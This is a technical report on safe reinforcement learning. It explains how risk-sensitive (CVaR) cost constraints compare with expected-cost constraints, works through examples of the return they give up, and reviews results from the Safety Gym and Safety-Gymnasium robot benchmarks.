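# How Much Return Risk-Sensitive Constraints Cost in Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks

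## How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks score reward and safety

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that earned more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and requires the agent to collect reward while keeping that cost within a limit. The limit can apply to the average across runs, to the worst runs, or to every step. Stricter limits usually reduce the reward the agent collects, and much of the evidence on the size of that reduction comes from a few suites of simulated robot tasks.

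### The PointGoal1 task

PointGoal1 is one of the simpler tasks. Its robot, Point, moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, which is a circle on the floor. Each time it does, the goal moves to a new random spot, until the episode (one complete run) ends after 1,000 steps. Eight other circles are hazards. The robot can drive through them because Ray, Achiam and Amodei made them non-physical in the OpenAI paper that introduced the task, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a hazard, and 0 otherwise. There is also one vase, but hitting it incurs no cost at this difficulty level.

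The reward is mostly a reward for progress. If $D_{last}$ and $D_{now}$ are the distances to the goal before and after a step, then Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, from the documentation of the suite's successor, gives the reward for that step as

$$r_t = (D_{last} - D_{now})\,\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale, and the robot gets a bonus on arrival. Add these rewards up over one trip and every distance cancels except the first and the last, so a detour round a hazard loses no progress reward at all. What it loses is time. A robot that steers round everything reaches fewer goals in its 1,000 steps, and that is how caution lowers its return, the total reward of an episode. A robot that parks in a clear spot has no safety cost and no return either.

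The environment places the objects at random at the start of each episode. Only some layouts put hazards between the robot and its goals, so the same policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) can finish one episode at zero cost and take dozens of unsafe steps in the next. The cost of an episode is therefore random, and anyone who wants to limit it has to choose which feature of its distribution to limit.

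### Four limits on the cost of an episode

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward function $r$, a separate cost function $c$, and a cost budget $d$. An episode's return is $R$, and its safety cost $C$ is the sum of $c$ over all steps. The agent must find the policy with the highest average $R$ among those that stay within the budget $d$.

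An expected-cost constraint requires the average of $C$ to be at most $d$. A CVaR (conditional value at risk) constraint requires the average of $C$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes to be at most $d$, where $\alpha$ is called the risk level. A chance constraint allows $C$ to exceed $d$ in at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes, no matter by how much. A state-wise constraint applies at each step, and with costs of 0 and 1 it permits no unsafe steps.

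Mean episode cost and CVaR can differ widely. Suppose a trained agent produces costs of 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 110 over ten episodes, with a budget of 25 and a risk level of 0.2. The mean is 200/10 = 20, which is within the budget. The worst fifth consists of two episodes, so the CVaR is (25 + 110)/2 = 67.5, which exceeds it.

| Constraint | Formula | Value for the ten episodes | Met? |
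|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $E[C] \le 25$ | 20 | yes |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}(C) \le 25$ | 67.5 | no |
| Chance | $P(C > 25) \le 0.2$ | 0.1 | yes |
| State-wise | $c(s_t, a_t) \le 0$ at every step | 8 episodes contain an unsafe step | no |

At a risk level of 0.1, only the episode with 110 unsafe steps counts, so the CVaR is 110. At 0.5 the CVaR is 36, and at 1 it is the mean.

An agent that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same $d$ and $\alpha$. If an agent breaks the chance constraint, more than a share $\alpha$ of its episodes cost more than $d$. The worst share $\alpha$ then consists entirely of such episodes, so their average exceeds $d$ and the agent breaks the CVaR limit too. The ten episodes in the table meet the chance constraint but exceed the CVaR limit by a wide margin, so the reverse does not hold. In the terminology of *Data-driven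 Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a CVaR limit is a "safe approximation" of the chance constraint. The limit is stricter because CVaR depends on how large the worst costs are. If the 110 in the table were 900, the episodes would still meet the chance constraint, but their CVaR would rise to 462.5.

The expected-cost constraint is the loosest of the episode-level averages, and a policy can satisfy it while often exceeding the budget. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example with a cost budget of 1.95, where moving has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and staying put has neither. A policy that moves with 90% probability at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but it moves on both steps and exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes.

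Switching from the mean to CVaR while keeping $d$ fixed can make the constraint much stricter. Suppose the agent with the ten episodes improves only its worst one, so that its two worst episodes now have a cost of 25 each. Its CVaR is then exactly 25, which is the limit, but its mean cost has dropped to 11.5. An expected-cost constraint of 25 would allow a mean cost more than twice as high.

In an environment with randomness, no policy can guarantee that every step will meet a state-wise limit. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual relaxation, which caps the probability of a violation at each step. It also distinguishes safe states from feasible ones. A robot just outside a hazard and heading into it at speed is in a safe state, but that state isn't feasible if the robot's policy carries it into the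 hazard on the next step.

Researchers define $\alpha$ in opposite ways. For Yang and colleagues, a small $\alpha$ means a cautious agent and $\alpha = 1$ means a risk-neutral one. For Günster and colleagues, $\alpha$ is the probability of staying safe and the risk is $1 - \alpha$, so caution increases as $\alpha$ approaches 1. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also puts the worst case at 1, but its limit applies to low returns instead of a separate safety cost. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses both conventions, since its formula treats $\alpha$ as a confidence level while its text describes an average over the worst $\alpha$-fraction of losses. From here on, $\alpha$ means the share of worst episodes, so a smaller $\alpha$ is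 more risk-averse, and a value of 0.9 in Günster and colleagues' notation becomes 0.1.

### How training enforces a limit

Most of the relevant algorithms use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty. At each step the agent receives its reward minus $\lambda$ times its safety cost, and training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement compares this to fining a self-driving car for collisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer has to guess the right fine in advance, whereas in the constrained version the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

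The update itself is one line:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Take the ten episodes again, with $\lambda = 0.10$, $\eta = 0.002$ and $d = 25$. Under an expected-cost constraint the measured cost is 20, so the multiplier falls to 0.10 + 0.002 × (20 − 25) = 0.09 and the agent has licence to be a little bolder. Under a CVaR constraint at level 0.2 the measured cost is 67.5, and the multiplier rises to 0.10 + 0.002 × 42.5 = 0.185. The same data push the two agents in opposite directions.

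The price also lands on different episodes. In the convention used here, Chow and colleagues' formula for CVaR reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

With $\nu = 25$, the ten episodes give 25 + 5 × (85/10) = 67.5, as before. Episodes with cost below $\nu$ add nothing to the expectation, so an algorithm that follows this formula penalises only the tail and weights each unit of cost there by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the tail is the tenth of episodes with the highest cost, and the weight is 10.

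Lagrangian training tends to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier accumulates past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the budget $d$, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to $d$. The penalty is then heaviest when the agent no longer needs it, and cost falls well below the budget before the multiplier comes down enough to stop the fall. Because of these swings, the final return in a results table can depend on when in the swing training stopped. Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by adding terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change.

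So far the measured cost has come from complete episodes. Many algorithms instead get it from a cost critic, a neural network that predicts how much safety cost will follow from a given state and action. The simplest kind predicts only the mean, which is enough for an expected-cost constraint. A CVaR constraint needs the shape of the distribution, or at least its spread. Yang and colleagues' first version learned a mean $Q$ and a variance $V$ and treated the future cost as Gaussian, which gives the closed form

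$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V},$$

with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the fraction is about 1.75, so the critic adds 1.75 standard deviations to the mean.

The Gaussian formula works poorly when the cost distribution has a long tail. The costs of the ten episodes have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 31. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula gives a CVaR of 63, close to the true 67.5, but for $\alpha = 0.1$ it gives 74, when the true value is 110. An agent relying on the second estimate would greatly underestimate its risk. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, acknowledge that the Gaussian critic may underestimate cost. They offer an alternative that learns the quantiles of the distribution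 directly, and found that it makes the agent more conservative. More recently, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, combine a quantile critic with a multiplier that follows the CVaR of actual episode costs.

The constraint a paper states can differ from the one its training loop enforces. Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if the CVaR of future cost stays within the budget from every step the agent visits, not just from the start of an episode. But their multiplier is updated using an average over a sample of stored steps, so slack at some steps can offset violations at others. They also discount future costs during training and convert the budget to match, which is an approximation.

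### The benchmark suites

PointGoal1 belongs to Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Besides Point, the suite has two robots, Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo, a quadruped that must first learn to walk. The tasks besides Goal are Button, in which the robot presses whichever button is lit, and Push, in which it moves a box to a target. Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many, so 18 environments have constraints. Level 2 of Goal has ten hazards and ten vases, and the vases now count toward the safety score. Other environments add pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles named gremlins. Ray and colleagues randomised the layouts so that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one route.

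Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a software link to the MuJoCo physics simulator that lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo, added robots and tasks, and published a library of 16 algorithms. They kept the navigation tasks and added velocity tasks, in which standard simulated bodies such as Ant, Hopper and Humanoid earn more reward by moving faster but have to stay within a speed limit.

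Reward and safety always conflict in velocity tasks, because the constraint limits the speed that earns reward. In navigation tasks, they conflict only when something unsafe is in the way, and how often that happens depends on the random layout. Ji and colleagues found that algorithms' results oscillate much more in navigation tasks, which they link to the greater randomness. A limit on the worst episodes should also have more effect in these tasks, since a policy whose episodes all have about the same cost has a CVaR close to its mean.

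The literature also includes two smaller suites. Gronauer (2022) built Bullet Safety Gym, which has 16 environments and runs on the freely available PyBullet physics engine. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released GUARD, which includes algorithms designed for state-wise constraints.

What "safe" means in an experiment depends on the constraint and its threshold. Safety Gym reports a cost at every step, but Ray and colleagues deliberately left the form of the constraint to the algorithm and the threshold to the human designer. Their own experiments used an expected-cost constraint with $d = 25$, or 2.5% of the steps in an episode. Ji and colleagues also used 25, which has become a fairly common choice but isn't a property of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues illustrate their method on a Doggo task with a limit of 200.

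### The three standard measures

Ray and colleagues proposed three measures for judging a training run. The first two describe the agent at the end of training: its average return per episode and its average safety cost per episode. The third, the cost rate, is the total safety cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps, so it includes harm done while the agent was learning. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average safety cost per training episode was equal to the budget. Ray and colleagues concede that a steady run can have the same cost rate as one that alternates between reckless and overly cautious behavior.

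"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks every agent that breaks the cost constraint below every agent that keeps it. Between two agents that keep it and have had the same amount of training, one ranks higher if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Taken literally, with the paper's cost limit of 25, this rule places an agent with a mean cost of 26 and an excellent return below one that never moves. In practice, the paper allows for noise around the limit.

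To average across tasks with different scales, both teams divide returns by the return of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without constraints. A normalised return of 0.4 means 60% less return than unconstrained PPO. The teams normalise cost differently. Ray and colleagues report the excess over the cost limit as a fraction of PPO's excess, so an agent within the limit scores 0. Ji and colleagues divide the whole cost by the limit, so an agent exactly at the limit scores 1, and a score of 0.4 means its cost was 60% below the limit.

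All three measures are averages, so they suit an expected-cost constraint but understate the benefit of a CVaR constraint. The agent with the ten episodes and its repaired version, with mean costs of 20 and 11.5, would both count as within the limit. If the repair lowered the agent's return, the standard scores would show the full loss, but not that the episode with 110 unsafe steps was gone. Researchers who test tail constraints therefore have to add a tail statistic to their results.

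## How much return a stricter constraint must cost in theory

Even a perfect learning algorithm would usually achieve a lower return under a stricter safety limit. If $R^*(\alpha, d)$ is the best return any policy can achieve while keeping the $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ of its episode cost within $d$, then replacing an expected-cost constraint with a CVaR constraint on the same budget lowers the best achievable return by $R^*(1, d) - R^*(\alpha, d)$. Trained agents often lose more than this, but a better algorithm could avoid the extra loss.

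### Why the best return cannot rise

Lowering $\alpha$ drops the mildest of the episodes being averaged, so the average stays the same or rises. For the ten episodes in the previous section, it rose from 20 at $\alpha = 1$ to 110 at 0.1. A policy that meets the limit at one risk level therefore meets it at every larger one, but may not meet it at smaller ones. Similarly, a policy that stays within a budget of 10 also stays within 25. Tightening $\alpha$ or $d$ can only remove policies from the allowed set, so the best return in that set stays the same or falls. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) also explains the trade-off by this shrinking set, and notes that the set's size depends on the randomness of the environment as well as on the risk level.

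The required loss of return is zero if a best policy under the expected-cost constraint already meets the CVaR limit, which happens when its cost varies little between episodes. In the HalfCheetah velocity task, a robot that always runs just below the speed limit has no safety cost in any episode, so its CVaR is zero at every $\alpha$. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports agents that behaved like this, with a return of about 2,870 and a CVaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.1$. On the navigation task PointPush1, agents trained with the same algorithm had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but a CVaR of 204. This is about the highest CVaR possible with that mean, because the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the cost, which limits CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ to ten times the mean.

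Trained agents don't always follow the theoretical ordering. Suppose an agent trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ meets its limit and earns a higher return than an agent trained at 0.5. The first agent's policy also satisfies the second agent's looser constraint, so the second agent fell short of its own optimum by at least the difference. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, for example, the agent at $\alpha = 0.9$ earned 0.56 and the expected-cost agent earned 0.27, though each figure averages only three training runs.

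### The two-step example

In most benchmarks nobody knows $R^*$, but it is easy to find in the same paper's two-step example, which has a budget of 1.95. Each move adds 1 to both the return and the cost, so both equal the number of moves.

The best policy always moves on the first step and moves on the second with probability $p$. Its cost is 2 in a share $p$ of episodes and 1 in the rest. As long as $p \le \alpha$, the worst share $\alpha$ contains all the episodes with cost 2 and some with cost 1, so

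$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{2p + (\alpha - p)}{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{p}{\alpha}.$$

Setting this to 1.95 gives $p = 0.95\alpha$ and a return of $1 + 0.95\alpha$, which is the highest any policy can achieve. The worst share $\alpha$ of episodes may average at most 1.95 moves, so some of them must have fewer than two. Every episode outside that share therefore has at most one move, and the overall average is at most $1.95\alpha + (1 - \alpha) = 1 + 0.95\alpha$.

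If an agent must move with the same probability $q$ on both steps, it moves twice in a fraction $q^2$ of episodes. At the two smaller risk levels in the table, its CVaR is $1 + q^2/\alpha$, so the largest $q$ the constraint allows is $\sqrt{0.95\alpha}$, which gives a return of $2q$.

| Risk level $\alpha$ | Best return | Return with equal probabilities | Loss the constraint requires | Extra loss from the restriction |
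|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.475 | 1.38 | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.095 | 0.62 | 0.855 | 0.48 |

The restriction does not reduce return under an expected-cost constraint, because only the average number of moves matters. Under a CVaR constraint it wastes budget, because the restricted agent sometimes moves twice and sometimes not at all, and the episodes without a move do not offset the ones with two. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent earns 44% less return than the constraint would have allowed.

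Real algorithms also restrict policies. In their later version, Yang and colleagues limit the policy to a convenient family, such as Gaussian distributions over actions, and require a minimum amount of randomness. They recommend setting that minimum low, or dropping it, when safety is critical. In the two-step example, any forced randomness on the first step would lower the best return at small $\alpha$.

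A stricter constraint can also reduce return when the agent can't observe how much cost it has accumulated. Suppose an agent has a one-half chance of incurring an unavoidable cost of 1 on its first step, and can then choose to earn a reward of 1 at a further cost of 1. The limit on total cost is 1. An agent that knows its cost so far takes the reward only if the first step had no cost. Its total cost is then always 1, and its average return is 0.5 at any risk level. An agent that doesn't know its cost so far can still average 0.5 under an expected-cost constraint by taking the reward half the time. Under a CVaR constraint at $\alpha = 0.1$, it can never take the reward, because any chance of a total cost of 2 would push CVaR above 1.

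A policy that minimises CVaR may need to depend on the cost accumulated so far. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) states that the time step, current state and accumulated cost are enough information for such a policy, and *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) uses the same idea by adding the remaining budget to the state. These results concern agents whose objective is CVaR itself. According to *Saute RL* (2022), it may still be an open question whether they carry over to agents that maximise return under a CVaR limit. Other algorithms update the risk level during the episode instead of the budget. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that this approach can overrate some policies and so choose a suboptimal one. A standard navigation agent has no count of the unsafe steps it has already taken,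 which could explain part of the return it loses under a tail constraint.

### Trading the risk level against the budget

A tail constraint at budget $d$ works like an expected-cost constraint at some lower budget. If episode costs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula in the previous section gives a lower budget of $d - \sigma\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$. The fraction $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$ is the average of a standard normal variable over its worst share $\alpha$. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, show that this average equals the density at the threshold where the worst share begins, divided by the probability $\alpha$ of exceeding that threshold.

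The fraction is 0.195 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.798 at 0.5 and 1.755 at 0.1. Subtracting $\sigma$ times the fraction from $d$ gives the highest mean cost that the constraint permits, or the implied mean budget. For $d = 25$ it is:

| Standard deviation of episode cost | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.03 | 21.01 | 16.23 |
| 10 | 23.05 | 17.02 | 7.45 |
| 15 | 22.08 | 13.03 | none |

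With a standard deviation of 10, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the implied mean budget from about 23 to 7.5. With a standard deviation of 15, the implied budget at $\alpha = 0.1$ is negative, so no policy with that much spread can meet the limit.

A designer can therefore get some of the effect of a smaller $\alpha$ by lowering $d$. If the cost has a standard deviation of 10, a CVaR limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$, a CVaR limit of 15.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and an expected-cost limit of 7.45 all permit the same mean cost. In single-run comparisons on velocity tasks, Tetteh and Fleming brought the tail cost within budget by training expected-cost agents with a lower internal budget.

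But this conversion depends on the spread. At a standard deviation of 5, the same three constraints permit mean costs of 16.2, 11.4 and 7.45. The spread also depends on the policy, so it can change during training. Under the CVaR constraint at $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that reduces its standard deviation by 1 can take 1.755 more unsafe steps on average, whereas the lower expected-cost limit allows it no more. If the agent can make episodes more alike while giving up little return, the CVaR constraint should therefore reduce return less than the lower expected-cost limit that gives the same tail.

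Without the Gaussian assumption, there are only loose bounds on the implied mean budget. Because costs are never negative, a mean cost of at most $\alpha d$ always satisfies the constraint, and a mean above $d$ always violates it. For $d = 25$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the implied mean budget is therefore between 2.5 and 25.

For expected-cost limits, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best return is a concave function of the budget. Each further cut in the budget therefore lowers the best return by at least as much as an equal earlier cut. For example, an agent could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for a budget of 10 and the best policy for a budget of 30. Its mean cost would be at most 20 and its expected return would be the average of the two policies' returns, so the best return at a budget of 20 is at least that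 average.

The coin toss doesn't work for CVaR, because half the episodes would still have the higher costs, and these would fill the worst share of episodes, which CVaR averages. In the two-step example with $\alpha = 0.1$, a budget of 2 allows the agent to move every time and earn 2. Cutting the budget to 1.95 lowers the best return to 1.095, but cutting the budget further to 1 only lowers the return to 1. With a budget just below 1, the best return drops to about 0.1. Costs in Safety Gym take many more values, which should make such drops more gradual, but a small change in $d$ could still change the best return a lot if policies fall into a few distinct types, such as crossing a hazard field or going round it.

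### Losses that a better algorithm could avoid

The four sources of return loss are the constraint, error in the cost estimate, the optimiser, and exploration. Only the loss from the constraint is unavoidable.

An estimate that is too high makes the agent give up return unnecessarily. One that is too low can raise the return, but only because the agent breaks the limit. The same cost critic can produce both errors at different risk levels. For example, suppose costs follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail and a standard deviation equal to its mean. In this report's convention, Norton and colleagues' formula for its CVaR is the mean times $1 - \ln\alpha$. With $d = 25$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the true implied mean budget is 14.8, but a Gaussian critic with the right mean and variance would give 13.9, making the agent slightly too cautious. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the true budget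 is 7.6, but the Gaussian critic would give 9.1, making the agent unsafe.

Even a critic that learns the whole distribution is less reliable at estimating CVaR when $\alpha$ is small. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in estimated CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles. If $\delta$ is 3 unsafe steps, the bound is 3 at $\alpha = 1$ and 9.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. But a designer who used the bound at $\alpha = 0.1$ to rule out a violation would have to aim for 15.5 unsafe steps instead of 25, which would reduce return even if the critic's estimate was accurate. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an "intrinsic" cost to the environment's cost to counter estimates that are too low. That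 could also make an agent overcautious where the original estimate was accurate.

The optimiser can lose return even with perfect estimates. This loss includes any caused by the policy restrictions described above, since the designer chooses them along with the algorithm. The multiplier can overshoot, and *CSPO* (2026) points out that the policy updates may also overshoot and oscillate around the cost limit where cost is very sensitive to small changes in the policy.

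*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies a deeper problem with penalties, which is that even the optimal multiplier may give no information about the optimal policy. In the two-step example with an expected-cost constraint, the optimal multiplier is 1, so the penalty for a move exactly cancels its reward. All policies, including never moving and always moving, then score the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that a Lagrangian method would end up moving about 90% of the time in this example, for a return of 1.8 out of a possible 1.95.

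The problem can be worse with a CVaR constraint, because there may be no multiplier that makes the best allowed policy optimal. Suppose the agent maximises its return minus $\lambda$ times the CVaR of its cost at $\alpha = 0.1$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the optimal policy is to always move, which breaks the limit. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the optimal policy is to never move. At exactly 1, any policy with the same cost in every episode scores zero, while the best allowed policy scores 1.095 − 1.95 = −0.855. Holding the threshold $\nu$ in the CVaR formula fixed at 1 solves the problem here, because the constraint then becomes a 9.5% limit on the probability of moving twice.

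Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use the same device in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* and prove that their relaxation is exact under certain conditions. However, their risk measure applies to rewards at individual steps rather than to episode totals. They note that earlier work on episode totals, such as Chow and colleagues', had not established any meaningful relation between the relaxed problem and the original.

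Exploration can fail independently of all this. An agent that avoids a region early in training may never learn that a safe and rewarding route runs through it. This happened in a maze where McCarthy and colleagues' baseline agent took neither of the two paths to the goal.

### Why a benchmark score does not reveal the split

Papers usually compare two trained agents, so both can fall short of their optima. The measured return loss is

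$$\text{required loss} + \text{shortfall of the CVaR agent} - \text{shortfall of the expected-cost agent}.$$

In the two-step example, suppose the baseline is the agent that earns 1.8 and the CVaR agent is the equal-probability agent, which earns 1.38 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The measured loss is 0.42, which is less than the 0.475 the constraint requires. The CVaR agent's return is 0.10 below its optimum, which raises the measured loss, but the baseline's is 0.15 below its own optimum, which lowers the measured loss by more. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the measured loss is 1.18, of which the constraint requires only 0.855.

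The amount of unused budget doesn't show how much return an agent gives up either. The equal-probability agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ uses its entire CVaR budget and still loses 44% of the available return. A HalfCheetah agent with no safety cost leaves its whole budget of 25 unsafe steps unused, but running too fast for 25 of its 1,000 steps might gain it very little.

In a simple enough task, one can calculate how much return a stricter constraint must lose. Yang and colleagues built a toy problem in which a spy goes on 100 missions and chooses a boldness $a$ between 0 and 1 for each. A mission's cost is uniform between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$, and its average reward is $0.25 + a + 0.25a^2$. If the spy is equally bold on every mission, the total cost is nearly Gaussian, with mean $100a$ and standard deviation $2.89a$. With a budget of 25, the highest boldness allowed is then 0.25 at $\alpha = 1$ and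 0.238 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so the best return falls from 51.6 to 50.2, or less than 3%. Mixing very bold and very timid missions would earn more, up to 56.25 at $\alpha = 1$, so requiring constant boldness also lowers the return. More boldness always earns more in this problem, so unused budget means lost return. Yang and colleagues found that their agents left more of the budget unused at low $\alpha$.

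Nobody has comparable formulas for PointGoal1, where the optimum depends on random layouts, robot dynamics and 1,000 decisions per episode. Experiments there can show that a loss was avoidable, if another algorithm earns more under the same limit, but not that it was required, because a better policy may exist that no algorithm has found. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints. As the penalties increased, return fell towards zero while CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, but say that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The constraint alone can't explain the result, since a robot that stayed parked in a clear spot would have met the limit with about the same return. Nobody knows how much a better algorithm could earn within that limit.

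## Return lost to average-cost limits, and its dependence on the budget

Agents trained under an expected-cost constraint often lose more than half their return, even though this constraint is looser than a CVaR constraint with the same budget. Much of the difference in return between a CVaR agent and an unconstrained one may therefore be unrelated to risk aversion. The loss under an expected-cost constraint depends heavily on the budget, and part of it comes from training rather than the constraint.

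### The 2019 Safety Gym scores

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with a budget of $d = 25$ and three training runs per environment. PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, ignored the safety cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the usual penalty with an adjustable multiplier. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is a form of TRPO that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives each return as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. The last column gives CPO's excess over the budget as a fraction of PPO's excess.

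| Environments | TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CPO's excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 1.094 | 0.24 | 0.331 | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| Level 1 | 1.127 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 1.061 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 1.436 | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

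TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 67% lower than PPO's and 70% lower than that of TRPO, its own unconstrained version. The gap with TRPO was 55% on level 1 and 86% on level 2, where unsafe objects are much denser. Both Lagrangian methods kept their average excess cost below 3% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the scores aren't the best each algorithm could achieve.

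Most of CPO's extra return over TRPO-Lagrangian (0.784 against 0.331) came from breaking the limit, as its excess cost was 59% of PPO's. An agent that randomly chose unconstrained PPO for 59% of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian for the rest would earn about 0.72, with roughly the same excess cost as CPO or less. Only about 0.06 of CPO's 0.45 advantage is an improvement on this mixture. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the budget by more than PPO did and earned little over half as much. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors in its updates.

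The Doggo scores suggest that the Lagrangian methods failed to learn. They achieved almost no return with Doggo, despite training for 100 million steps, ten times as many as with the other robots. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods achieved useful returns on the same tasks with Point.

The constraint can't require such a large loss. An agent could run PPO in some episodes and stand still in the others, which should give it neither cost nor return. If PPO averages $C$ unsafe steps, the agent can run it in a fraction $25/C$ of episodes, for a normalised return of $25/C$. That return would fall to 0.054 only if $C$ were about 460, but in Ray and colleagues' learning curves the cost with Doggo stays below 400 in every environment. Training probably fails because a robot that can't walk yet earns almost no reward but can still stumble into hazards. The penalty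 then teaches it to keep still before it has learned to earn enough reward to justify moving. Without Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian's average would be 0.47.

### Later baselines

Safety-Gymnasium's Ant robot has the same problem on the AntButton2 task. Ji and colleagues report that unconstrained PPO returned 36.15, with 95 unsafe steps per episode. Only two of the eight constrained algorithms stayed within the budget of 25: PPO-Lagrangian, which returned 2.72, and FOCOPS, which returned −0.04. Running PPO in 26% of episodes and standing still in the rest would also meet the budget on average and would return about 9.5, or slightly less if a moving obstacle sometimes hits the stationary robot. The constraint therefore requires losing at most about 74% of PPO's return, but PPO-Lagrangian lost 92%.

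Results were better on AntCircle1, where PPO returned 94.04 with 420 unsafe steps. CUP, which updates the policy for reward and then projects it back towards the constraint, returned 56.77 within the budget, 40% less than PPO.

In velocity tasks, the speed limit itself probably accounts for more of the loss. *OmniSafe* (2023), which introduced a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, reports average costs above 900 for unconstrained PPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, so these agents were speeding almost all the time. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the same PPO results with those of agents constrained to a cost budget of 25.

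The paper's own method, SDLA, solves directly for the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimises a smooth function on each batch of episodes, so it needs no step size for $\lambda$. The penalty switches on when the batch's mean cost, plus a second average cost that gives high-return episodes more weight, exceeds the budget $d$. If all episodes had the same cost, the penalty would switch on at $d/2$.

| Task | PPO, unconstrained | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-SDLA | PPO-SDLA's loss against PPO |
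|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,978 | 3,206 | 3,200 | 46% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,922 | 2,940 | 3,027 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 6,240 | 2,982 | 3,147 | 50% |
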